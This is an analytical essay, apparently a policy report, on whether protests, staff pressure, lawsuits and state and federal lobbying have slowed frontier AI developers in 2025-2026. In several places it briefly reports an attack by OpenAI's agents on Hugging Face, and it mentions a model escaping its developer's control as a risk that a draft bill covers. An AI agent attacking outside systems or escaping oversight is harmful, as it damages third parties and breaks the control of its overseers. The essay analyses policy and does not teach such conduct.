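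The executives gave other reasons for their later statements. Amodei attributed his call for slower progress to self-improving AI and to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when PauseAI started asking for one, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He may not have wanted to credit protesters, but his reasons explain the timing better than the protests do.

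No protest is known to have changed a model's release date or a training run. OpenAI delayed work in 2026 for reasons unrelated to protests. In July, Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. In early September, the company delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards and make sure the model met a cybersecurity threshold.

Protesters were active in the same months as these delays. Showing that the protests caused the delays would require evidence from inside a company, such as an email or a former employee's testimony that managers were worried about protests.

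The record with politicians is similar. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence in early September, nearly seven weeks before the walkout. Sanders had also met two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at its offices in February, which is closer to insider lobbying than to protest. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, criticised President Trump's AI policy in Campbell's report on the March protest, but he had already supported AI safety legislation. In Britain, PauseAI complained in February that the government had produced no new AI law and had not held a consultation. PauseAI supporters were still marching to Downing Street for stricter rules in November.

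Protests have won some press coverage, though it is hard to separate from coverage of the events that prompted them. When PauseAI demonstrated outside Downing Street in September, the headline of IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026) led with Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's warning that the chance of human extinction within a decade was more than 10%. The warning was the main news, and the protest gave reporters a scene to describe and someone to quote.

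### Pressure from inside the companies

Employees have leverage that marchers lack, because AI companies need their skills. The usual example is Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, which Google gave up in 2018 after thousands of its employees signed a letter against it and about a dozen resigned. Their demand was narrow, and Google could meet it without changing its main business.

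In 2026, Anthropic's management and the Pentagon could not agree on contract terms to prevent the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the military's main supplier of AI services. On 3 March, about three dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters, and some chanted at employees to quit. That week, OpenAI was reportedly negotiating for more safeguards in its contract, after an earlier attempt had failed to reassure the public.

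Staff opinion may have influenced those safeguards. In a leaked memo, Amodei wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms mainly because it "cared about placating employees", and he dismissed most of its safeguards as theatre. If he was right, concern about staff led OpenAI's managers to change the contract's wording but not to reject the contract. However, Amodei was an angry rival guessing at another company's motives, and he soon apologised for the memo's tone and said it no longer reflected his considered views.

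In both disputes the Pentagon found another supplier, so one company's refusal mainly changed who did the work. Similarly, customers who switch from one frontier developer to another don't slow frontier AI. Many of the protesters outside OpenAI told Platformer that they had recently stopped using ChatGPT, but several were loyal users of Claude, and one had felt pushed towards Gemini.

In July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement about the pace of AI itself. It had 1,134 signatories at first and more than 1,200 within two days. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, so that a slowdown would be possible later, but they did not ask for one yet. Fortune (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident appears to have caused the alarm that led to the statement.

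Amodei signed the July statement, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language, so it was hardly a staff revolt like the one over Maven. The only obvious split was at Meta, whose chief scientist signed on the same day that Zuckerberg complained about doom. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the signatories' companies "could just stop", but according to the statement, competition prevents any company from stopping alone. Employees could test how far that is true by threatening to withhold their work, as some did over Maven, but the statement contained no such threat.

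Jacob Coxon attracted more attention in early September when he resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report pointing out that Amodei published his first essay on pacing a few days later. The resignation may have affected whether or when he published, but he did not list it among his reasons.

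Coxon's effect on the protest movement is clearer. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Joseph Miller, the group's director and one of the two people at its first protest in 2023, told the newspaper that three years of steady growth had "suddenly" given way to a rush of new supporters. He gave Coxon much of the credit.

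## Lawsuits against AI companies

Unlike protesters, a judge can order an AI company to stop training a model. No court is known to have given a frontier developer such an order, although four nonprofits asked for one in November 2026. Most suits against AI companies are about something else, such as copied books, a user's death or the control of a charity. One way to judge whether such a suit could slow frontier AI is to ask whether a complete win for the plaintiff would force the company to train its next model later or with less computing power.

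### How a suit can slow a developer

A lawsuit can slow an AI company most directly through an injunction, which can forbid the company to train a model, release it or use certain data. In American federal courts, even a plaintiff who has won the case must meet four conditions to get a permanent injunction. The Supreme Court restated them in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). The plaintiff must have suffered an irreparable injury, money must be inadequate compensation for it, the balance of hardship must favour an order, and the order must not harm the public interest. An AI company would probably fight hardest over the last condition, by arguing that stopping one American laboratory would help its rivals, including those in China.

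Damages raise a developer's costs, but they have to be very large to slow it down. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright case is 0.6% of that. Damages also usually compensate for past conduct, so they are more likely to slow a company if it expects to pay again for each new model, or if they frighten its investors.

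A lawsuit can also make a company's internal information public. Before a trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. Legislators, regulators and other plaintiffs can then use what emerges, even if the original suit fails. But judges can keep documents sealed, and a suit dismissed early may reveal nothing.

A company may settle a lawsuit by promising to change its conduct, even in ways that a judge would have no power to order. The plaintiff may prefer money, though, and usually only the parties to the settlement can enforce the promise.

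### Why suits fail

Plaintiffs need standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the US government would intercept their calls. The Supreme Court held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs couldn't create standing by spending money to avoid a danger they only feared. Someone who sues in federal court over a future AI catastrophe would face the same objection.

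State courts can be more willing to let organisations sue. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sue under the state's unfair competition law if it has spent resources countering a threat to its existing mission. The nonprofits suing in San Francisco rely on that law, which helps explain why they stress the work they had to put aside.

A plaintiff who sues before any harm occurs may be too early, but waiting for the worst effects to appear can mean missing the filing deadline, which often runs from when the plaintiff learns of the wrongdoing. Even within the deadline, a judge may refuse an injunction to someone who waited while others invested money in reliance on the existing arrangement.

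Plaintiffs also have to prove that the defendant caused the harm. This is difficult when a chatbot is one of many influences on a troubled user, and even harder when the harm has not happened yet and any of several companies might cause it.

A German climate case shows how courts treat harm that has not happened yet. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the energy company RWE for a share of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake. In May 2025 an appeals court in Hamm accepted that large emitters could in principle be liable, but rejected his claim because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house in the next 30 years at only about 1%. Many AI researchers put the probability of an AI catastrophe higher, but estimates of AI risk come mainly from theory and surveys of opinion, whereas the court could send experts to examine the lake.

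### The record of climate suits

Climate litigation is probably the best guide to how often such suits succeed, because its plaintiffs also ask courts to restrain rich companies over a danger that everyone shares. *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026), a Grantham Research Institute report, counts 249 new climate cases in 2025 and more than 3,600 since 1986, in 62 countries. More than 50 of the 2025 cases were strategic suits, filed against companies to advance climate action, and there have been 434 such suits since 2015.

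Two kinds of climate case against companies are most like a suit to stop frontier AI. In one, plaintiffs seek damages for a company's contribution to climate change, and in the other, they try to stop its high-emitting activities. Courts have begun to consider both on their merits, but Setzer and Higham report that none has yet resulted in damages or an order to change behaviour. A Dutch court did order Shell in 2021 to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2024. Many of the cases are undecided and could still succeed, but the record so far suggests that the 10% chance of a year-long ban in the earlier invented example, where a company weighs a march, a lawsuit and a blocked site, may be too high.

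Other climate suits have done much better. Plaintiffs have won more than 65% of the decided cases over misleading climate claims. Since 2015, 215 cases against governments have reached a country's highest court, and more than half ended in favour of climate action. Courts seem more willing to enforce a specific duty, such as honesty in advertising, than to hold one company responsible for a global danger. It might therefore be easier to sue an AI company for breaking a published safety promise than for building something dangerous.

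Suits can also cost a company money before anyone wins. *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (Sato, Gostlow and Higham, 2024) found that companies' share returns were on average 0.41% lower than expected after a new climate case or an unfavourable decision. For the Carbon Majors, mainly the world's largest fossil fuel producers, returns were 0.57% lower than expected after a filing and 1.50% lower after an unfavourable decision. Cases with a new legal argument, or in a new jurisdiction, had larger effects. An earlier version of the paper (Sato, Gostlow and colleagues, 2023) found no statistically significant effect from filings against companies outside the Carbon Majors.

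Many shares move by more than these percentages on an ordinary day, so the effect is only visible when researchers average over many cases. For a company worth $1 trillion, the Carbon Majors' figures would still mean losing $5.7 billion in market value when someone sues and $15 billion when a court rules against it. Suits against AI companies would also often be novel. But a lower share price doesn't stop an oil company from drilling, and the study did not measure whether companies cut their emissions.

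### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best-known attempt to change an AI developer through the courts. Musk helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. The following year, OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise more capital. Musk sued in August 2024, and two of his claims reached a verdict. The first, breach of charitable trust, was that his donations came with a binding duty to keep OpenAI a charity. The second, unjust enrichment, was that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had improperly profited from the shift to a for-profit structure. He also accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, of helping them.

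Musk asked the court to undo the for-profit structure, remove Altman and Brockman, and make the defendants pay OpenAI's nonprofit $130 billion to $150 billion (reports differ on the amount). These remedies could have affected scaling. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had raised only $130.5 million in donations, about one two-thousandth of its new computing contract with Microsoft. In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, Frazier (2025) points out that the structure may affect how willing investors are to fund the company, whether staff want to stay, and how much computing power the company can buy.

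In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring before the trial. But she indicated she would be inclined to block it if Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI denied that any such trust existed. In a motion that October, OpenAI (2025) also argued that Musk had no standing to enforce one, and that he had filed some of his claims too late.

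Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial on 27 April 2026, and on 18 May a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that he had sued after the three-year limit had passed. *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that he needed to show he could not have discovered the alleged wrong before August 2021, but the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans by that year. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they did not consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and said she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

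Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The judge suggested that Musk would struggle to win the appeal because the jury had made a finding of fact, which appeals courts rarely overturn.

The two sides also disputed Musk's motives. He signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, but founded xAI, now SpaceX's AI company, that same year. OpenAI's lawyers said he was acting out of jealousy and regret, and had once proposed a for-profit structure under his own control. Musk's side could answer that the damages were to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to him. But xAI would have gained from a weaker OpenAI, and has sued it separately. A judge dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit in June 2026 (South China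 Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). Musk's company is also pursuing antitrust claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone, after settling with Apple, the other defendant (Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*).

A rival's motive for suing doesn't make its legal claim wrong, and a rival can afford a case that few nonprofits could. But a rival wants to slow its competitor rather than frontier AI as a whole. If Musk had won his case against OpenAI, frontier development would have slowed only to the extent that OpenAI was ahead of the other laboratories.

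Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, testified at the trial that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay models, and that its requests for more information had also caused delays at other times. Outsiders would probably not have learned this without the lawsuit, and it is better evidence of a delay than anything the protests have produced. However, the delays may have been short, and Kolter was talking about releases, not training.

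### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

While Musk was suing, a separate campaign asked public officials to deal with the same restructuring. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit based in California, and the attorneys general of both states can act for the public that a charity is meant to serve. Delaware's Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024. That December, OpenAI proposed giving control of its business to a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) and leaving the nonprofit to run charitable programmes.

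In April 2025, legal scholars, AI experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees urged both attorneys general in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain* (2025), to stop OpenAI's restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that same month to sue OpenAI and move its charitable assets to independent nonprofits. It cited the 1990s, when California regulators required nonprofit health providers that became companies to fund independent foundations. OpenAI (2025) replied that it was obeying the law and that the petition had the facts wrong.

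On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Neither attorney general sued, and in October both agreed not to object to a revised plan. The table compares it with the original.

| Issue | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Nonprofit gives it up | Nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
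| Safety and security decisions | Directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests | Directors may consider only the mission |
| Power to halt a release | No stated role for the nonprofit | Nonprofit's safety committee can halt one |
| Independence of the nonprofit's board | Separate charity | At least two directors who don't sit on the company's board, within a year |
| Cap on investors' profits | Reportedly removed | Removed |

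The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to publish a yearly report on its mission, make senior staff available to the attorney general's office every quarter, and give 21 days' notice before a change of control or mission. Disputes go to a San Francisco court.

It is hard to say how much the campaigners contributed. OpenAI said it changed its plan after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the two attorneys general, and Jennings had started her review six months before the April letters. Musk's suit may have helped too. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, suspected that the March 2025 order in his case was partly a signal to the attorneys general to act (Wiblin and Chan Loui (2025), in *Emergency pod*).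 If so, the suit strengthened the bargaining position of the attorneys general even though Musk lost, as McCann's account of pay equity would predict.

The attorneys general got further than Musk partly because they had fewer hurdles. Nobody doubted their standing to sue, and courts rarely hold delay against a government. They also had leverage, because OpenAI wanted to complete a transaction that investors were waiting for and could do so safely only if the attorneys general agreed not to object.

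The agreement they obtained might still do little to slow frontier AI. According to the memorandum, the safety committee already had the power to halt releases, so the agreement only preserved that power. The two formal delays that Kolter described may have come before the agreement. The committee also oversees safety practices during development, but its stated power to halt covers the release of "models or AI systems" and doesn't mention training. OpenAI could obey an order not to release a model and keep working on its successor.

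Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The campaigners were less pessimistic, but they found several causes for concern when they checked OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Ten months after the deal, OpenAI had not named the second independent director. The campaigners also could not establish whether the safety committee knew about the earlier security failures that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

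The agreement may even have sped up AI development by making it easier for OpenAI to raise money. It removed the cap on investors' profits and obstacles to selling shares to the public. To slow OpenAI, the attorneys general would probably have had to refuse the restructuring altogether, and its rivals could still have carried on developing AI.

### Copyright

Copyright suits directly concern training, because developers copy enormous numbers of books, articles and programs to train their models. If that copying is illegal, a company may have to pay for licences or remove the material. American law also allows judges to order infringing copies destroyed, and some plaintiffs argue that this could include a trained model.

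American courts have mostly not gone that far. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on the defence of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. One of them, William Alsup, held that Anthropic could lawfully train on books, but not build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the settlement got final approval in July 2026. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to withdraw its models or stop training on books it had bought.

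The other judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta but warned that copying to train AI will often be illegal, because models can flood the market with competing work. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, issued the strongest ruling for copyright owners. It held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defence for training a legal search tool on summaries of cases from Westlaw, a rival product. ROSS had closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, so litigation can put a small AI company out of business. But the court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, and its rulings don't bind courts in California or New York, where plaintiffs have brought most of the large cases.

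Plaintiffs can also lose on procedure, as Musk did. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against OpenAI and Microsoft by programmers whose public code the companies had used. The judges ruled that the programmers had not made clear enough that they wanted to challenge the use of code as an input to AI (Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*). The combined suits by authors and news publishers against the two companies were still undecided in November, according to the Authors Alliance.

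Even a clear win for copyright owners would probably make training more expensive rather than stop it. Most owners want payment, and Luders's model suggests that a developer would pay as long as a licence cost less than doing without the data. The richest developers could afford the most licences, so the companies at the frontier might suffer less than those trying to catch up. An order to destroy a leading model would delay its developer more, since replacing the model would take months and a great deal of computing power.

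### Harm to users

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. More than a dozen private suits over alleged harms have followed or joined it, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. The eight allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that its protections for young people lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states.

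These plaintiffs avoid some of the hurdles of suing over a future catastrophe. The deaths have already happened, the families have an obvious stake, and the states are partly alleging deception, as in lawsuits over misleading climate claims, which plaintiffs usually win. Causation is still in dispute. Florida also opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT had advised the suspect in a 2025 university shooting, and OpenAI answered that the chatbot had given only factual information available from public sources (Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026)).

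If the states and families won everything they could reasonably expect, OpenAI would pay compensation and penalties, check users' ages, and change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It could do all of this and still train its next model on schedule. The suits could affect the pace of development indirectly if OpenAI decided to test every new model for longer before release. They also matter more to a company about to sell shares, because it has to tell investors about serious legal risks. But the cheapest way to avoid another such suit is to make the chatbot safer for vulnerable users, which has little to do with how fast models become more capable.

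### A direct request to stop

Unlike the other suits, the nonprofits' suit in San Francisco asks the court to order a slowdown. An order against all five companies would cover most American frontier AI development, so none of them could gain by continuing while the others stopped. It would also avoid the antitrust problem with a voluntary slowdown, because companies that obey a court order are not conspiring with one another. A joint settlement would be riskier for the companies, because the chatbot subscribers already suing over an alleged agreement to slow down could also object to the settlement.

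The plaintiffs sued under California's unfair competition law, which makes standing easier to establish but limits what they can win. Private plaintiffs can get an injunction or the return of money a company took from them, but not damages. So if the judge refuses an injunction, the suit can slow the companies only through what it reveals or through a settlement.

The judge has good reasons to be cautious about an injunction this broad. It would have to define "new model", and someone would have to check that five companies complied. It would also hurt customers and employees who had no part in the case, and leave Chinese developers free to continue. In a comment on *Emergency pod*, a former court clerk noted that American courts have rarely dismantled a huge business. The clerk cited Standard Oil in 1911 and the Bell telephone system in 1982, both after overwhelming evidence of antitrust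 violations.

The plaintiffs could more realistically win a narrower order. They can cite the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and a judge might, for example, forbid a company to test models with hacking skills unless they are isolated from the internet. That could delay some training runs, as OpenAI's pause after the attack did, but it would be closer to a safety rule than to a moratorium.

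### Suits against state laws

AI companies can also use the courts. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, which aims to prevent discrimination when companies use AI in important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The company argued that the law was too vague, that it regulated development in other states, and that it violated the right to free speech by forcing xAI to change how it trained its chatbot, Grok. On 24 April, the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, saying that the law endangered American leadership in AI. Three days later, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Faegre Drinker.

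xAI therefore got a temporary halt in 18 days, while Musk waited 21 months for a verdict that didn't decide his main complaint. This comparison slightly overstates xAI's advantage, because the Colorado law had not yet taken effect. The order only kept things as they were, which courts find easier than ordering a business to change. In another case, a federal court refused xAI's request to block a California law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

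Neither law limits how fast anyone can build AI, so the suits have little immediate effect on frontier development. xAI's legal arguments could matter much more. If courts accept that a state may not regulate development elsewhere, a company could escape a state's limits on training by moving the work out of state. If they accept that training a model is protected speech, the federal government would also find it harder to impose such limits.

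Climate litigation suggests that campaigners should expect more of these suits. Setzer and Higham classify about 12% of the climate cases filed in 2025 as attempts to obstruct climate action. In the United States, about 20% of that year's cases tried to stop existing climate measures from being weakened or abolished, which occupied lawyers who might otherwise have sued for stronger ones. Companies also have allies in government. A bill introduced in Congress in 2026 would end many of the pending suits against fossil fuel companies, and New Zealand's government plans a law to shield companies from climate liability.

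## Lobbying for and against limits on frontier AI

By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws specifically about frontier AI. All three require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires independent audits. None of the laws limits how much computing power a developer may use or makes a company ask permission to train a model. Several earlier drafts were stricter, but supporters gave up some provisions to get a law passed.

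### California's two attempts

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing for many models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Cyprus Mail (2024) reports that developers would also have had to plan how to turn off a model that went wrong. This requirement covered models in training as well as finished ones, and developers would have had to meet it before training began. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer whose model failed that standard would have had to delay the release or change the model, but the bill set no cap on computing power.

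The sponsors of SB 1047 included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and Encode, a youth group that campaigns on AI. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. The bill placed duties on developers, auditors and companies that rent out computing power. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites experts who said that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

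Anthropic initially objected too. According to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese report on Amodei's later account of his work on the bill, he expected a veto unless at least one large AI company was neutral. He wrote several alternative designs for the bill, discussed them with its sponsors, drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and phoned the governor, a kind of access few volunteers could get.

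In August 2024, legislators amended the bill to remove a planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to narrow the state's power to act before harm occurred, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

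Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That objection supports a broader law, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, was narrower. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. His stated objection therefore probably does not fully explain the veto.

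SB 53 requires these companies to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. Legislators added compulsory outside audits to the bill in July 2025 but later removed them, so a company only has to disclose whether it uses outside evaluators. They made the bill stricter in one respect, by lowering the death toll that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

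Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying it would prefer federal rules but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025). Amodei told KQED that the precise tests in SB 1047 might have gone out of date quickly. *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reports that two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber for Progress, opposed even the milder SB 53.

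SB 53 has one provision that could delay a model. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, so a promise there to stop under certain conditions becomes legally enforceable. However, the developer writes the framework and can revise it, so it can remove the promise if it expects to meet those conditions.

### New York and Illinois

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators. An early version required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but the final text does neither. The final text also dropped a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the provision most likely to delay a release. Encode supported the bill, while Andreessen Horowitz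 and other technology investors opposed it.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which became law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Amodei says Anthropic played a key part in getting it passed. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic also sought laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

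| Bill | Given up along the way | Main provisions of the last version | Could it hold up a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | New regulator, wider power to act before harm | Safety tests, audits, shutdown plans, ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes, if the model failed the risk standard |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | Compulsory outside audits | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Only if the company's own framework required it |
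| RAISE, signed in 2025 | Outside audits, whistleblower protection, ban on deploying unreasonably risky models | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Very unlikely |
| SB 315, signed in 2026 | Audits survived | Published framework, incident reports, annual audits | Only if a company chose to wait for an audit |

An annual audit does little to slow AI development because it isn't tied to any particular model. A company that releases several models a year can train and sell them between audits. If an audit were required before each training run, the developer would have to wait for the auditor.

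The European Union's AI Act covers more models, and its strictest duties start at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers above that level must evaluate their models, reduce risks, report incidents and protect their systems from attack. The voluntary code that explains how to comply calls for outside evaluations, but lets a developer skip them if the model resembles one already considered safe or if no suitable expert is available. According to CSIS, European negotiators never seriously considered a shutdown requirement. The EU rules may add testing time, but they don't limit scaling either.

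### Who gets to regulate

Opponents of state AI laws have mostly tried to get the federal government to override them. Their main argument is that companies can't reasonably follow fifty sets of rules. The White House adds that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, Biometric Update reports. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, the two sides are fighting over AI's image as well as the venue for regulating it. Viewing AI mainly as a contest with China makes federal regulation seem natural, while viewing it mainly as a hazardous product gives states a good claim to protect their residents.

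The table shows how often the proponents of an override changed venue.

| Date | Venue | Attempt | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Congress | Ten-year ban on state AI rules, attached to a budget bill | Dropped |
| Late 2025 | Congress | Override attached to the annual defence bill | Dropped |
| December 2025 | White House | Executive order against state AI laws | In force, but can't repeal a state law |
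| March 2026 | White House | Recommendations for a federal law | Not enacted |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission | Statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | Proposed |
| July 2026 | House of Representatives | FRONTIER Act, with a partial override | Under revision |

Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws twice tried to attach it to a bill that Congress was reluctant to reject, and failed both times. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, describes the start of the second attempt, which ended when Republicans dropped the measure from a defense bill (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

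President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) notes that California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI rules than any other state since 2016. But by June 2026, states were increasingly passing AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

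Threats may still have had some effect. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its law against AI discrimination with a weaker version before any court had ruled on the suits against it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, holds that the new version lost many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado's legislators had already been arguing over the law, so the suits may have been only one reason for the change.

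Campaigners for regulation also look for favorable venues. They turned to the states when Congress wouldn't act, and Anthropic's choice of Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana suggests an effort to find Republican allies. Some now see an opportunity in Congress. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but opposed passing it as written, wanting a narrower override and stronger federal powers.

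Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would stop states from adding their own obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting.

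Trahan has since proposed changing the override so that federal law sets a floor rather than a ceiling. States could then require more than the federal law does, but not less. If Congress required an audit every two years, for example, Illinois could keep its annual audits, which a ceiling would cancel. Trahan outlined the proposal in a summary dated 19 November but had yet to release the full text.

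At the start of December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrode state AI laws. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so the next version of the FRONTIER Act will probably be more favorable to the states. To become law, it would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. A stalemate would leave the state laws in place.

The federal government has restricted frontier models without a new law. On 12 June 2026, CSIS reports, it used export controls to block people who aren't US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The block restricted the models more directly than anything in the state laws, but it didn't stop Anthropic from training their successors.

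### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. The draft showed what an AI company was asking lawmakers for in private.

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Blocking a model would take several steps:

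1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer. The developer may pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk reports it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. The department makes its own detailed case to a federal court.
4. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It must consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

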